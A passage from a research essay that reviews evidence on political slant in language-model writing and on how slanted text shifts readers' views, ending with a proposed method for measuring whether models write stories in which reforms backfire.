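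A preference for restored tradition could also produce an asymmetry gap without any preference between left and right. Suppose a model makes 50% of new schemes backfire but only 10% of reforms that bring back something old. If 80% of the left-coded reforms in a sample are new schemes and 40% of the right-coded ones are, then 42% of the left-coded reforms and 26% of the right-coded ones would backfire, a gap of 16 points. The gap would shrink or reverse in a country where the left wants to bring back public railways and the right wants to try something new.

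Models don't appear to favour tradition in every respect. In an article for the University of California, Pohl describes research by Nina Beguš, who found that AI systems kept producing formulaic, low-tension versions of the same story. Yet a quarter of the stories from newer models such as GPT-4 included same-sex love interests, and one included a polyamorous relationship. A model can therefore combine a conventional plot with progressive social values, and counting backfires would measure only the plot.

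Prompts can override a hopeful default. Rettberg and Wigers cite earlier research by Torsa Ghosal showing that AI produces certain acceptable types of story about immigrants who apply for asylum. In *Automating victimhood in rage baits* (2026), Ghosal asked ChatGPT for English and Bengali stories about migrants that were designed to make readers angry. The stories established that a character was innocent or corrupt through a series of similar episodes with little causal connection between them. A story like that could be slanted against an immigration reform and still contain no backfire, because it never shows the reform causing the harm.

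## Tests of political slant in model writing

Studies of model-written fiction barely cover party politics. Tests of political slant do cover it, but most examine answers and arguments, which can favour one side without telling a story.

### Questionnaires and free writing

The most common test makes a model answer a political questionnaire by choosing from fixed options, though few people use chatbots this way. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined three such questionnaires with tests of free writing. The conversational models he tested, which are now old, leaned left on both kinds of test. Base models scored close to the centre on the questionnaires but leaned slightly left in the policy recommendations they wrote. Rozado suspects that base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, which would make their centrist scores largely noise.

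Newer models also answer multiple-choice and open-ended questions differently. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same political topics in both formats. Among seven models with downloadable weights, the two kinds of answer correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue about 71% of the time. Multiple-choice answers therefore give some indication of what a model will write, but they are a poor guide to what it will write on any particular topic.

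An overall score can also hide large differences between topics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to vote on bills, court cases and survey questions in the role of an American legislator, judge or voter. Many models looked moderate only because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Such a model might well write stories in which reforms fail on some topics and succeed on others, and its average position would not show which topics those were.

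### Realistic requests for help with writing

In *IssueBench* (2026), Röttger, Hinck and colleagues built a test from writing requests people had made to chatbots. They started with the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations and used GPT-4 to find about 32,100 English messages about political issues. They then grouped similar messages and drew up a list of 212 issues, such as "the legalization of marijuana".

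About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four annotators removed the issue and any slant from each message but kept everything else, including the spelling mistakes, which produced 3,916 distinct templates. One is "write me a poeem about", followed by a gap for the issue. Röttger and colleagues then combined every template with a neutral version of every issue, a version that calls it good and a version that calls it bad. This gave about 2.49 million prompts, of which they used 636,000 in their tests.

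A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each response as only favourable, mostly favourable, neutral or ambivalent, mostly unfavourable, or only unfavourable, with a separate label for refusals. A comparison with human labels showed that it often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one.

The ten models tested had clear default stances. With neutral prompts, a single label covered at least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses on 180 of the 212 issues. That label was favourable for 67 issues, neutral for 69 and unfavourable for 44. The model was most negative about subjects such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, on which few people would want a different stance. But it was consistently positive about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide American voters, and ambivalent about the ethics of abortion. The other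 models behaved very similarly, with the clearest differences on Chinese politics.

To compare the models with voters, Röttger and colleagues used answers from American visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions, which had data on 20 of the issues. They scored each group of voters, and each model's responses, as the share in favour minus the share against, so a group with 70% in favour and 30% against scores 0.4. On average, the models were 0.27 points from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters. Every model was closer to Democratic voters on all but three issues. The models were more opposed to the death penalty than either party's voters, scoring about −0.5, while Democratic voters were almost evenly divided, at −0.04.

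This is stronger evidence of a left lean than questionnaires provide, because it comes from many prompts that resemble ordinary use. But it covers only 20 American issues, and people who choose to vote on a website may not represent their party. Röttger and colleagues collected the last responses in July 2025, so none of the models is current.

Some of the test's templates also ask for stories and leave the outcome open, which makes them close to the prompts needed to study backfire plots. But the five-point scale doesn't separate backfires from other unfavourable stories. A story in which legal marijuana leads to more addiction would count as unfavourable, and so would one in which legalisation changes nothing or a greedy company corrupts the town council. Röttger and colleagues also pooled stories with essays, speeches and other formats, so their results don't show whether the lean is the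 same in fiction.

### Matched subjects

A model can give both political sides what they ask for and still help one more skilfully. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 50 pairs of subjects, one left-coded and one right-coded, such as regulation and deregulation, or drug decriminalisation and the war on drugs. They used five templates to ask each model to argue, give evidence or simply tell the user that a subject is good, bad, right or wrong, for a total of 1,000 paired queries per model.

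A judge model, GPT-5.5, then gives two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it reads both answers in a pair together and rates their rhetoric as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately as helpful, partially helpful or unhelpful. The second score is meant to catch models that look balanced because they hedge about everything.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
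|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Phan and colleagues listed 38 techniques to help the judge recognise bias, and several could make a reform look like a failure. The closest to the backfire plot, which they call spotlighting outcomes, is dwelling on one side's failures or the other side's successes. A model's explainer might describe at length the overdoses in a city that decriminalised drugs and mention the fall in arrests only in passing. If the same model describes a police crackdown mainly by its arrests and passes over the overdoses, the two texts together are slanted, even though each may be accurate.

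Another technique is presupposition, building a disputed claim into a sentence about something else. Phan and colleagues give the example of a phrase that begins "The impact of the failed policy". A writer who opens a story in "the years after decriminalisation failed" never has to show how the policy failed or whether it was to blame. A writer can also undercut a success with "but". "Overdoses fell, but residents felt less safe" leaves a worse impression than "Residents felt less safe, but overdoses fell", although the facts are the same.

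These techniques could make a modest success seem like a disappointment, or an ineffective policy seem harmful, though none of them amounts to a backfire plot. A fourth technique on the list, false causality, could add the missing suggestion that the policy caused the harm. If a more dangerous drug reaches the city soon after decriminalisation, a writer can make the coincidence look like a backfire by putting the two events side by side.

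The low scores show that models often treat paired subjects differently, but not which side they favour. A model that always favoured the left and one that always favoured the right could both score 38%. Phan and colleagues illustrate the unequal treatment with GPT-5.5, which criticised Christianity at length but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam, but one example can't establish which way a thousand pairs lean. The helpfulness score doesn't show direction either, because it averages all the answers. If helpful counts as 1, partially helpful as a half and unhelpful as 0, a model that helps the left and refuses the right gets 50%, the same as one that partially helps both.

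Some of the pairs are also badly matched. Systemic racism appears as the left-coded counterpart of rugged individualism, presumably because the left talks about it more. The judge could mark a model down for readily arguing that rugged individualism is good but hesitating to argue the same of systemic racism, even though that difference isn't political bias.

The ranking also depends on the judge. Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with four judges for all the models in the table except Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ranked first of these six, on the average of the two scores, when acting as the judge. The differences at the top were small, so the ranking means little, but every judge found a good deal of inconsistency in all six models.

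The main limitation of these tests for studying the backfire plot is that the prompts dictate the conclusion. If a model told to argue that decriminalisation is bad answers that decriminalisation increases addiction, it is following instructions, so the answer doesn't show what the model would write by default.

### What the companies have published

The same model can do well on one paired test and badly on another. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on the company's own test of even-handedness. Phan and colleagues ran the same test on Opus 4.7 without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its website and got 90%, but the model's Sentiment Consistency was only 39%.

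Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 mostly American topics, with each pair requesting help from opposing political positions. A judge model decides whether the two answers are about equally helpful. It would mark down a model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, but it doesn't search for dozens of rhetorical techniques. In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

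Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that comparison, which is a concern. Anthropic checked a subsample with GPT-5 as the judge, and the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, in some of the disagreements GPT-5 accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

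Anthropic's test does include stories, but its prompts specify a political position. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the prompts and grading, gives the example "tell me a funny story arguing that…". The judge compares creative answers for originality, execution and how engaging they are. Suppose one user asks for a story arguing against regulation, another asks for one arguing against deregulation, and in each story the policy ruins a town. If the stories are equally well written, the model passes, and it should, because both users got what they asked for. The test can't show what the model would have written if the prompts had specified no position.

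OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one, through a neutral one, to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking checks the answers for five kinds of bias and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The kind most relevant to policy explainers is asymmetric coverage, in which an answer emphasises one perspective when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one.

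OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than its earlier models. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses would be higher, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

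OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did. So at least part of a model's slant depends on how the user writes.

### Loaded wording

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested this kind of influence directly in ten models, using questions on ten contentious topics set in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one treatment, they changed only the politically loaded terms, so one version of a question might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". Averaged over all the models and both answer formats, changing the terms moved the model's stance 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side that prefers the term used.

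The new term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched questions for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for the three closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna. Reversals were less common when models answered in free text, at 9.8% and 1.2%. The free-text rate for the downloadable models is uncertain, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge model scored the answers.

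Another treatment changed the question's assumptions. One version of an immigration question might mention pressure on public services, while the other mentions economic growth. The average difference was larger, at 1.14 points, and for eight of the ten models it was larger in free text than in multiple choice. Some of this difference is reasonable, since people would expect an answer to a question about pressure on public services to discuss them. Even the paired terms don't always mean exactly the same thing.

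These results matter for any comparison of stories about reform. Many critics of the war on drugs use that phrase for the policy, while "drug decriminalisation" is fairly neutral. If a model made the war on drugs backfire more often than decriminalisation, the label could be part of the reason. A prompt that opens with a crowded emergency ward also builds in an assumption about how bad things are.

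The user's politics can have a similar effect. When a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, the models' answers shifted towards that side, and the gap between answers under the two biographies ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points. A model may therefore have no single default for political subjects, especially if it remembers earlier conversations. Two people with opposing politics could ask for the same story about decriminalisation and each get an ending that suits their views, although the experiment used survey questions, not stories.

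### Preferring to do nothing

Models might also disfavour reform whichever side proposes it. The best evidence is in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Its first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the greater good, and others set moral rules against cost-benefit reasoning. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

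In the dilemmas about rules and consequences, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the human participants. Psychologists call this tendency omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found it again in a second study with 490 people. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could change their recommendation even when the physical action stayed the same.

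A reform is an action that often leaves some people worse off for the benefit of others. A model with omission bias might advise a council against decriminalising drugs because it could harm some people, even if more would benefit. If the same caution influenced the model's stories, reformers in them would tend to regret what they had done. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientist Andrew Hall raises the related concern that models that aim for neutrality could reinforce the status quo.

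But the finding is weak evidence about the plots models write. A model can endorse inaction in a dilemma without predicting that action would fail. People who refuse to harm one person to save five usually do so because they think it would be wrong, and they generally accept that it would save the five. The tendency to answer "no" also makes the finding harder to apply to reform, because a model might answer "no" both to adopting a policy and to rejecting it. Cheung and colleagues also found that the models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good, a tendency that would favour many reforms.

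A preference for inaction can favour either side, depending on the policy already in place. It would work against decriminalising drugs where they are illegal, but it would protect the left's policy from reversal where a government has already decriminalised them. It could produce an asymmetry gap only if one side's reforms in the sample involved more change than the other's. The models in these studies are also several generations old.

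### Unequal facts

A model that writes more harshly about the war on drugs than about decriminalisation may be biased, or the war on drugs may have a worse record. Developers and researchers accept this in principle. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate as well as balanced, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Phan and colleagues include false balance, giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus, among their 38 forms of manipulation. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality, which they say nobody has defined well.

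Röttger and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both cite a 2024 study by Fulay and others, which found that training models to be truthful tends to make them lean left. This could be because the facts favour the left, or because the examples people use to teach truthfulness resemble left-leaning writing in other ways. The result shows that developers can produce a political lean without trying to, but not whether that lean is accurate.

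The objection is strongest for questions about what a policy did and much weaker for disputes about values. Evidence about deterrence can inform a view of the death penalty, but no evidence settles whether the state should be allowed to execute people. The models' writing in *IssueBench* opposed the death penalty more consistently than the voters of either party did. Facts that favor one side also cannot explain the effect of replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented migrants", since the facts about migration are the same in both versions.

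Models seem to lean less when they are given the facts. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political reports from centrist news outlets. They measured how closely each summary resembled coverage of the same event by left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Most summaries were about equally close to both. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right's coverage than the other models' were, but by at most 0.005 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The measure is crude, because two articles about the same event can be very similar overall and still assign blame differently. Still, the result suggests that slant depends heavily on how much the model has to choose for itself, which is almost everything in a story with an open outcome.

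Comparing a model's policy explainers with the results of the reforms they describe would answer the objection, but few of the reforms that parties fight over have had a rigorous trial.

### From arguments to plots

There is fairly good evidence that language models, at least those up to mid-2025, lean left in essays, policy recommendations and similar writing about American issues. The simplest prediction is that this lean carries over to plots, so that left-coded reforms would tend to succeed and right-coded ones to backfire, making the asymmetry gap negative. Most of the available evidence on slant therefore counts against the expectation that models spread conservative stories about failed reform.

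The prediction could fail because a text can criticise a reform without using a backfire plot. Suppose a model criticises the reform in 20% of its texts about left-coded reforms and 60% of its texts about right-coded ones. If half the critical texts on each side use a backfire plot, the backfire rates are 10% and 30%, so the left-coded rate is 20 percentage points lower. But a model that portrays left-wing reformers as well-meaning and right-wing reformers as callous might use a backfire plot in 90% of its critical texts about left-coded reforms and only 20% of those about right-coded ones. The rates would then be 18% and 12%, so the left-coded rate would be 6 points higher, even though the model is three times as likely to criticise right-coded reforms.

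If only 20% of a model's explainers about decriminalisation are critical of it, the share that describe it backfiring can hardly be much above 20%. The same limit may not hold for the model's fiction, because a story, unlike an explainer, usually needs something to go wrong, and in a story about a new policy the policy is an obvious candidate.

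## What slanted accounts do to readers

If a model's stories keep showing one side's reforms failing, their political effect depends on whether they change what people think. Researchers have tested the effects of some kinds of slanted text by having people read accurate summaries that differed in framing, meaning emphasis and wording, or write with an assistant that favoured one side of an argument. The experiments on plot, however, used novels, films and television programmes made by people.

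### A strike and a student protest

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compares accounts of two events in American history. In the Seattle General Strike of 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work from 6 to 11 February. In 1968, student groups in the Third World Liberation Front campaigned for universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour, and their protests led to the creation of Ethnic Studies departments.

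The researchers recruited 1,912 people to resemble the US population and randomly assigned each to one of four sources. One group read summaries of both events taken from Wikipedia. The other three groups read default, liberal or conservative summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions drawn from survey data. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

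| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The effect size is the difference in average opinion divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's opinions vary. An effect of 0.14 is small. If you picked one reader of the default summaries and one reader of Wikipedia at random, the first would have the more liberal opinion about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate towards a somewhat liberal stance, but this overstates it, because the average moved only a tenth of a point and happened to cross 3.5.

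The overall result for the default summaries is also less secure than it looks. The summaries had no statistically significant effect on liberal, moderate or conservative readers when the researchers analysed each group separately. This is partly because the samples were small. If the groups were equal in size, only about 160 people of each ideology read each version, too few to detect such a small effect reliably. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, and it moderately favoured no effect in all three groups.

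The deliberately slanted summaries had clearer effects. The liberal version moved each of the three groups about 0.2 points in a liberal direction. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, moving them 0.17 points in a conservative direction. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have been better at writing the liberal version because it was closer to the model's own leanings. They found that the model's default summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing.

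The experiment varied the framing, but none of the four versions was meant to change what the strike or the protests led to. A backfire version of the strike would have to claim, for example, that it turned the city against unions and left workers worse off. That is a much bigger difference than a change of emphasis. It could affect readers more, or they might be quicker to dispute it.

### Whether people notice the slant

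Readers may discount a slant they can see, and Americans see one in models' political answers when researchers ask them to look for it. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a survey in which 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared answers side by side without knowing which model wrote them.

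*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford, with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, in which people rated the political slant of models' answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

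An Alibaba model answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and people rated it as left-leaning. They were apparently responding to both the omissions and the position.

The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people rated them as less biased and of higher quality and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. Perceived slant changed most among Republicans. It's unclear how the same instruction would affect a story, because an answer can present both sides of a dispute, but a story about a reform usually has to show what happened.

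*AI's Political Architecture*, a later update by Hall, reports ratings of models released up to late summer 2025. People rated all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and they rated Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the most left-leaning. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant. Hall also found that models' ratings of slant often differed from people's.

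These ratings don't show whether the answers changed anyone's mind. The raters were also told to look for slant and had a second answer to compare with the first. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an essay usually sees only one answer and hasn't been told to look for slant.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People who write with a slanted model are much less likely to notice the slant. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Hidden instructions steered the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another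 or ignore it.

People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in any given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large opposite effect. Some people were probably just saving effort, since the effect was largest among those who finished quickly. But the assistant also influenced people who took four to six minutes, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

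The assistant also affected people's answers to a survey they took after writing. Among those who had used the favourable version, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. These are somewhat larger than the 0.14 for GPT-4o's default summaries, but Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant strongly one-sided and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. An assistant might have less influence on someone with long-held views about taxes.

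Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who probably disagreed, said they were not. The two groups are approximate because the researchers asked people for their original opinions only at the end, when the assistant might already have affected their answers.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how such an assistant changes the writing process, using the same question about social media. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say, so writers spent their time judging the assistant's ideas and developing the ones they accepted. A topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay if a suggestion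 had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had copied directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

This suggests how a default plot could spread into stories that people write themselves. Suppose someone begins a story about a city that makes its buses free, and the assistant offers a sentence in which the buses are soon too crowded to board. The writer might reject the sentence but keep the idea, and invent commuters who return to their cars. But nobody in these studies was writing a story, and a novelist with a plot in mind may be harder to influence than someone who has to write five sentences about social media.

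In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions as a rating, as bullet points or as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned these into a new paragraph, and the researchers asked people to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the changes were minor. Most of a model's wording would therefore reach other readers unchanged. This doesn't show that people accept text they disagree with, because many of the paragraphs may already have been accurate.

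### Dystopias and talent shows

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, tested the effect of dystopian stories in which ordinary people rebel against a cruel elite. In their first experiment, 272 adults either answered questions immediately or first read a passage and watched scenes from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*. Two later experiments with students used *The Hunger Games* again and, for comparison, had other students watch violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films or follow real news reports about anti-government protests in Thailand.

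Participants rated how justifiable various actions would be against an unjust government, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating from 20 to 27 for armed rebellion and from 21 to 27 for violent protest. It made no difference to civil disobedience, which people already rated at about 74. The *Fast and Furious* scenes had no significant effect, so violence on screen doesn't seem to explain the increases.

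Jones and Paris argue in Good Authority that fiction can be more powerful than real news, because *The Hunger Games* raised support for violence by seven to eight points compared with the Thai reports. The evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests, because students in the same experiment who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion only about five points higher than students who saw nothing, and neither difference was statistically significant. American students may also care more about the heroine of a blockbuster than about a political crisis in a country they know little about.

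Jones and Paris found no sign that dystopian fiction makes people distrust politicians or withdraw from politics, though many people fear it does. So a gloomy story about politics doesn't necessarily make readers resigned. Someone who reads that free buses brought a city to a standstill might conclude that the council should leave transport alone, or that it should have banned cars.

Eunji Kim, in *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility*, tested a plot that ends in success. Many popular American reality programmes show ordinary people who work hard and win money or a career. Kim showed people a clip of less than five minutes from one of four such programmes, including *Shark Tank*, where entrepreneurs pitch to investors, and *America's Got Talent*. A comparison group watched a woman get help with her aggressive dog, a story of improvement without financial gain. Kim recruited 763 people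 online and another 203 at farmers' markets, flea markets and festivals in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where they watched the clips in a converted truck.

Viewers then said how far they agreed with statements such as "Anyone who works hard has a fair chance to succeed". On a scale from 0 to 100, watching the success stories raised belief in economic mobility by 5.5 points online and 6.8 points in the truck. For comparison, Republicans and Democrats in the truck who had watched the dog differed by about 11 points. In further experiments, Kim found that these programmes also reduced support for redistributing income, even though they didn't mention policy.

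The online effect was 15 points among Republicans but only 1 point among Democrats. Kim attributes this difference to the story appealing most to people who already believe in self-reliance. The sample in the truck was too small to confirm the difference. The online result resembles that of the conservative history summaries, which had a clear effect only on conservatives. The liberal summaries, however, influenced readers of every ideology.

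Neither set of experiments shows how long the effects last. Jones and Paris mention no follow-up, and Kim leaves the question to future research. In Kim's national survey of 3,004 people, those who regularly watched six or more of these programmes scored about 4 points higher on belief in mobility than those who watched none, after allowing for income, party and many other factors. That is no more than the effect of a single short clip. If every episode added to the last, regular viewers should be much further ahead, so the effect probably fades or soon reaches a limit. But the survey can't settle this, because it compares different kinds of people at one moment.

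### The same reform with two endings

None of these experiments presented the same facts about a reform once as a backfire and once as a success, and then measured readers' attitudes. Such an experiment is possible because real reforms often have mixed results. Suppose a city makes its buses free to reduce traffic. For six months the buses are so crowded that some passengers go back to driving, and traffic rises by 4%. The city then buys more buses, and by the end of the second year traffic is 6% below its original level.

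The backfire version could mention the second-year figure briefly at the start and spend the rest on the six months of chaos. The success version could mention the chaos briefly and end with quiet streets. Both would contain every fact. A third group should read the facts as a plain list. Otherwise, a difference in support between the two stories' readers could mean that the backfire version lowered support, that the success version raised it, or both. For fiction, the researchers would have to change the ending itself, because what happens to the traffic is part of the plot.

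To test for a political effect, the experiment would also need a right-coded reform, such as letting private bus companies compete, with the same figures. Readers could then say whether they supported that reform, other reforms from the same side, and government action on traffic in general. If the backfire story lowered support for all of these equally, it would be making readers pessimistic about reform rather than favouring a party.

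To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one from GPT-4o's default summaries, the experiment would need about 800 readers for each version, or 4,800 for three versions of two reforms. Comparing supporters with opponents would take more readers, but it matters because an average can hide how each group changes. Suppose supporters of free buses rate the idea at 80 out of 100 before reading the backfire story, and an equal number of opponents rate it at 20. If the story persuades only the opponents, and their rating drops to 12, the average falls by just 4 points, from 50 to 46, while the gap between the groups widens from 60 points to 68.

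## How to test a model for the backfire plot

Researchers would learn more about a model's defaults by counting backfire plots directly than from any of the indirect evidence. They already have most of the methods they need, including realistic prompts, pairs of opposing political subjects, coding schemes for stories and ways to correct a judge model's mistakes. Nobody seems to have combined them for this purpose, so this section's design is a proposal and the results in its worked example are invented.

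### Matching the reforms

Suppose two prompts describe the same city, which wants more of its children to learn to read. In one prompt the city hires teachers to make classes smaller, and in the other it gives parents vouchers to spend at private schools. The rest of the wording is the same. In the United States, vouchers are associated with the right, and many people would associate hiring more public-school teachers with the left.

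A researcher could instead pair adopting a policy, such as rent control, with abolishing it. This keeps the subject constant, but one reform is new and the other restores an earlier arrangement, so a tendency to favor restoration could look like a political lean. Pairing two different reforms aimed at the same problem avoids this, but one of them may have worked better in real life. A good test would include both kinds of pair and report their results separately.

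People from the left and the right should check the pairs before the model writes anything. Equal numbers from each side could say which side would propose each reform, how big a change it is and whether the wording sounds neutral. The researcher would drop a pair if the two groups disagreed about its politics or thought one reform much more drastic than the other. Such a check could catch a pair like the one in Phan and colleagues' dataset that sets gun control against Second Amendment rights. That pair works for comparing arguments, but a right that people already have is not a reform and can't backfire. A better pair would be a law requiring a licence to buy a gun and a law letting people carry one without a permit, each meant to reduce shootings.

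A researcher who chooses reforms from memory will probably choose famous failures. A safer method is to draw them at random from a list fixed in advance, such as every proposal in the main parties' recent platforms. Results from the sample then apply to the whole list.

### Writing prompts that leave the outcome open

Each reform would appear in requests for a short story, a news feature, a history and a policy explainer. Röttger and colleagues designed their templates so that other researchers could insert new issues, and the templates include many requests for stories and articles, worded as users wrote them. A few are unsuitable, such as one that asks for "a very bad and chaotic rap". Using several templates for each genre would keep the result from depending on the wording of one request.

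It is easy to write a prompt that suggests how the story should end. For example, a prompt hints at failure if the city "rushes through" its voucher scheme, and at success if it "finally" hires enough teachers. Even naming the reform's aim may invite irony, because a story that opens with a promise to help children read seems to set up a twist. The prompt should usually include the aim anyway, because coders need it to judge whether the reform backfired. The researcher can run a smaller set of prompts without the aim to see how much difference it makes.

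Results should be reported separately for each genre. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the cultural values of 20 models using short scenarios in which both choices were defensible. Changes such as a new topic or an assigned role could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, although the models' ranking stayed roughly the same. A model's backfire rate in short stories may therefore be a poor estimate of its rate in explainers.

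The researcher should also leave the temperature at the setting people normally use. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns that lowering it can change the average result and increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, always taking the most likely answer triples that variance. Röttger and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.

A comparison with human writers should also use stories of similar length, because a longer story has more room for things to go wrong. The prompts in *StoryScope* asked for about 6,200 words on average, but Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote only about 3,000.

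### Coding what happens

Political scientists use the Narrative Policy Framework to analyse stories about policy. It divides a story into characters (heroes, villains and victims), a plot, a setting and a moral (*Framing Analysis of Health-Related Narratives*, 2024). *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) adapts these elements so that software can identify them. A test for backfires needs more detail about the plot.

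For each text, a coder would record whether the reform took effect, whether the problem got better or worse, what the text presents as the cause and what moral it states. Applied to the reading scheme, the answers would give these codes:

| What happens in the text | Code |
|---|---|
| More children learn to read | Success |
| Reading doesn't change | No effect |
| Reading gets worse because the scheme drives good teachers away | Backfire |
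| Reading gets worse after a court strikes the scheme down | Defeat by opponents |
| Reading gets worse because a recession closes schools | Outside cause |
| Reading improves, but the city closes its parks to pay for the scheme | Harm elsewhere |
| The text ends before anyone knows the result | Open |

Coders should apply the scheme both when the problem is at its worst and at the end of the story, because a story can end hopefully even after a reform backfires. They should also record who proposed the reform and whether that person meant well, to separate well-meaning reformers who make mistakes from villains.

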